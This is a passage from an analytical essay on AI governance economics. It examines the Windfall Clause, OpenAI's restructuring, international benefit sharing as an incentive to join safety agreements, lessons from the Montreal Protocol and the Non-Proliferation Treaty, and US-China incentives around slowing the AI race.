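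O'Keefe and colleagues proposed much lower donation rates. If a company gives a tenth of its profit and d is 0.3, enmity falls by only 7%. In the two-team race above, that would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to about 46%. A clause with this donation rate could raise a lot of money for people who need it, but it would do little to slow a race.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up money while others keep racing, but this means one refusal cancels it for everyone. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. That result applies to the period before anyone wins, however, and the model doesn't cover who would make a powerful winner pay.

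#### What companies have done since

No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause. OpenAI came closest by capping its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and giving anything above the cap to a non-profit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reported that no other company in the AI supply chain had to distribute profits above a threshold, and that OpenAI was planning to abandon its cap.

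OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Its investors can now earn unlimited returns, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company. According to Nolan (2025), the foundation promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to disruptions such as widespread job loss. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the non-profit had previously held most of the rights to the company's future profits.

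Whether the public lost from this change depends on how much OpenAI becomes worth. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that capped their returns at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion. If the company were eventually worth $500 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it were worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The Windfall Clause was written for outcomes like the second, where the new structure gives the public much less.

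The restructuring had another effect on safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not profit, when they decide on safety and security. A rule like this could restrain a company without requiring it to share any money.

Anthropic's promised public benefit fund, described earlier, is also a fixed share of the company. Neither it nor the OpenAI Foundation requires rivals to do anything in return, so they probably change the incentive to race very little. The Windfall Trust takes its name from the Windfall Clause. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes it as a project to build a global safety net for people who lose work to AI. OpenAI says the trust will run an international working group on economic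 policy and others in several regions. The trust and the global dividend from AI wealth that Yelizarova proposes in *The Missing Institution* both address lost income more than racing.

### Paying countries to join a safety agreement

Most countries have no frontier AI company to restrain. They could still weaken an agreement by hosting data centres for companies that want to escape its limits, or by building advanced models later. They also have a reason to free-ride on other countries' restraint.

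Dennis and colleagues define international benefit sharing as efforts to widen access to AI's economic and social benefits. Countries can share computing power, data and skills, give others access to finished AI systems, or transfer money. If only members of an agreement receive these benefits, joining becomes more attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also describes a penalty for staying out. An international organisation would certify countries that follow common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

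Suppose a country could earn $3 billion a year by hosting data centres outside the rules. If members offered it only computing power and services worth $1 billion, it would stay out. If they also stopped buying $2.5 billion of its exports while it remained outside, it would do better to join, because it would then have $3.5 billion in benefits and exports instead of $3 billion from data centres.

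People favour benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want faster growth in poor countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, some want allies for the United States or China, and others see a moral duty. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. If this is right, making benefits conditional on signing an agreement withholds something that people are already owed.

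A reward also has to be something countries would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that AI prices are falling and that people in most countries can use the leading services or download capable models. In early 2025, a year's subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, so cheaper access would have some value there. But governments that expect prices to keep falling may not accept limits to get cheaper access sooner.

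### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from harmful sunlight. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced most of them, but China and India, with over a third of the world's people, expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but both still stayed out.

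In June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By the end of 2019, donors had paid in more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009, and developing countries had ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 2010.

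The Fund's design made its promise credible. It paid for identifiable costs, such as converting a refrigerator factory, as they arose. Donors and recipients had equal numbers of seats on its committee, and a vote could pass only with a majority of each group.

The timing suggests the money brought China and India into the treaty, but the treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gave the trade restrictions much of the credit for keeping countries in, and argued that the payments made the treaty acceptable to poorer ones. The two measures came so close together that nobody can separate their effects with confidence.

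Two features of the ozone problem made agreement easier than it would be for AI. Chemical companies could make substitutes, so developing countries could replace old refrigerants and keep refrigeration. A country that accepts limits on frontier AI gives up gains of unknown size, so no fund could calculate how much to compensate it. Cheating on the ozone treaty can also be detected in the atmosphere. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Secret training of an AI model leaves no such trace, though large data centres are hard to hide.

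### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, rests on a different bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promised to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Trading peaceful technology for safeguards went back to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, which Dennis and colleagues mention as a possible model for AI.

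Delivery has been uneven. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many countries with cancer treatment, farming and reactor safety through its technical cooperation fund, which was roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and hardly any of them are poor. The countries with nuclear weapons have not disarmed.

About 190 countries nonetheless joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 there could be by the 1970s. But the promised technology may not be the main reason. Countries also wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons, and some had American or Soviet protection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, stressed that the two superpowers cooperated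 to press other countries not to acquire weapons. If the same holds for AI, agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any reward to other countries.

Countries have little reason to join a treaty for benefits they can get without joining. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, but it has obtained that technology too. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers then tightened their export rules, but they exempted India in 2008, and it now trades in civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons.

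The Indian test also shows how peaceful nuclear assistance can help spread weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because of the scrutiny their programmes attracted and the risk of sanctions. The disagreement matters for AI because general models are harder to confine to peaceful uses than a power station that inspectors can visit.

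### Who would gain from a slowdown

India has long objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the advantage of countries that got nuclear weapons early. Chinese commentators now make a similar objection to American proposals to slow AI.

After Dario Amodei published the essay described earlier, the state-owned China Daily called American AI leaders' proposals "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Qi writes for the Global Times, which is also state media and has a reason to present the proposal this way. But Amodei did call for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to maintain the American lead, so the charge has some basis.

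An invented example can show when a slowdown would hurt China. Suppose AI's gains are worth 100 and the winner of the race takes them all. The United States has a 70% chance of winning and China 30%. A full race ends in catastrophe 20% of the time, and a slower one 2% of the time.

| | United States can expect | China can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Full race | 56.0 | 24.0 |
| Slowdown that leaves the odds unchanged | 68.6 | 29.4 |
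| Slowdown with chip curbs that cut China's chance to 20% | 78.4 | 19.6 |

China gains from a slowdown that preserves the American lead, because catastrophe becomes much less likely, but loses from one that widens the lead. The two countries could agree to divide the gains, and any division that gave China between about 25% and 42% would leave both better off than the full race. But as in the threshold games, they might not agree on the shares.

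Even a good agreement might not last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a race between two states and concludes that an agreement's stability depends on how much a state can improve its chance of winning by breaking it first. If China could raise its chance from 30% to 45% by secretly resuming the race first, its expected payoff would rise from 29.4 to 36, and it would be tempted to do so. But if a full race had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement would yield only 22.5, and China would do better to keep it. Governments' beliefs about the danger of a race may therefore matter as much as how they divide the gains.

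*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that countries' incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of this lead. A country that expects to catch up soon loses more by stopping now.

#### Positions in late 2026

China's government does not deny the danger. The Straits Times reports that on 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that warned of AI's tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", or improving itself. The Foreign Ministry criticised "fearmongering" and called for "open and inclusive" development that benefited all countries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum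 in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

American leaders also prioritize staying ahead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that President Trump, asked whether the industry should slow down, said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Qi, also citing Reuters, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it would not settle who would gain from a slowdown.

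Lower-income countries have argued more about access and control than about pace. Wiaterek and Snoeij write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that these countries want sovereignty over AI and the means to build their own industries, while rivalry between the United States and China forces them to choose suppliers. They add that earlier benefit sharing seldom shifted power. For example, poorer countries have provided genetic material for research into pandemic products but usually haven't received the resulting benefits.

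The United Nations gives these countries a forum but little leverage. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue cannot impose limits on anyone. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In the seven-country survey described earlier, people in India and South Africa favoured international rules over national ones more than Americans did, but the US government has far more influence over whether such rules can work.

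### Obstacles to sharing with other countries

Like workers offered compensation, poor countries have reason to doubt promises of future money, because the largest AI profits may come years after these countries accept limits, if at all. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable if the donor withdrew them. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency. Poor countries would find it easier to trust payments that begin when they sign than a share of profits that do not yet exist. The Multilateral Fund similarly made its payments when factories converted.

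Sharing technology can also make a race more dangerous. When teams in the race model know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.6. If the leader shares technology and its lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.2. If it shares money instead and enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to 1. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe raise the same concern in a 2022 study cited by Dennis and colleagues, because a country too far behind to compete might join the race after receiving advanced technology.

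The leader could limit this danger by keeping the model on its own computers and giving others access, which it could cut off if someone misused the model. But it could also cut off access in a dispute over trade or votes at the United Nations. Recipients would be safer from such pressure if they had the model itself, but the leader could then no longer prevent misuse.

Finally, a country with no prospect of building frontier AI can do little about a race between two powers, however much it is paid. China and India mattered to the Montreal Protocol because CFCs from their future refrigerators could have undone other countries' cuts. By the same reasoning, a safety agreement would pay most to countries that could host or build frontier models, such as the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, which are not poor. The poorest countries, which have the strongest moral claim on AI's benefits,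 would have the least to offer in exchange for them.

Some lower-income countries have more to bargain with. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand better terms because AI companies want its customers. A group of such countries could bar from their markets any company that broke agreed safety limits, putting pressure on American and Chinese companies alike. But their governments might prefer to use that leverage to get the newest models sooner.
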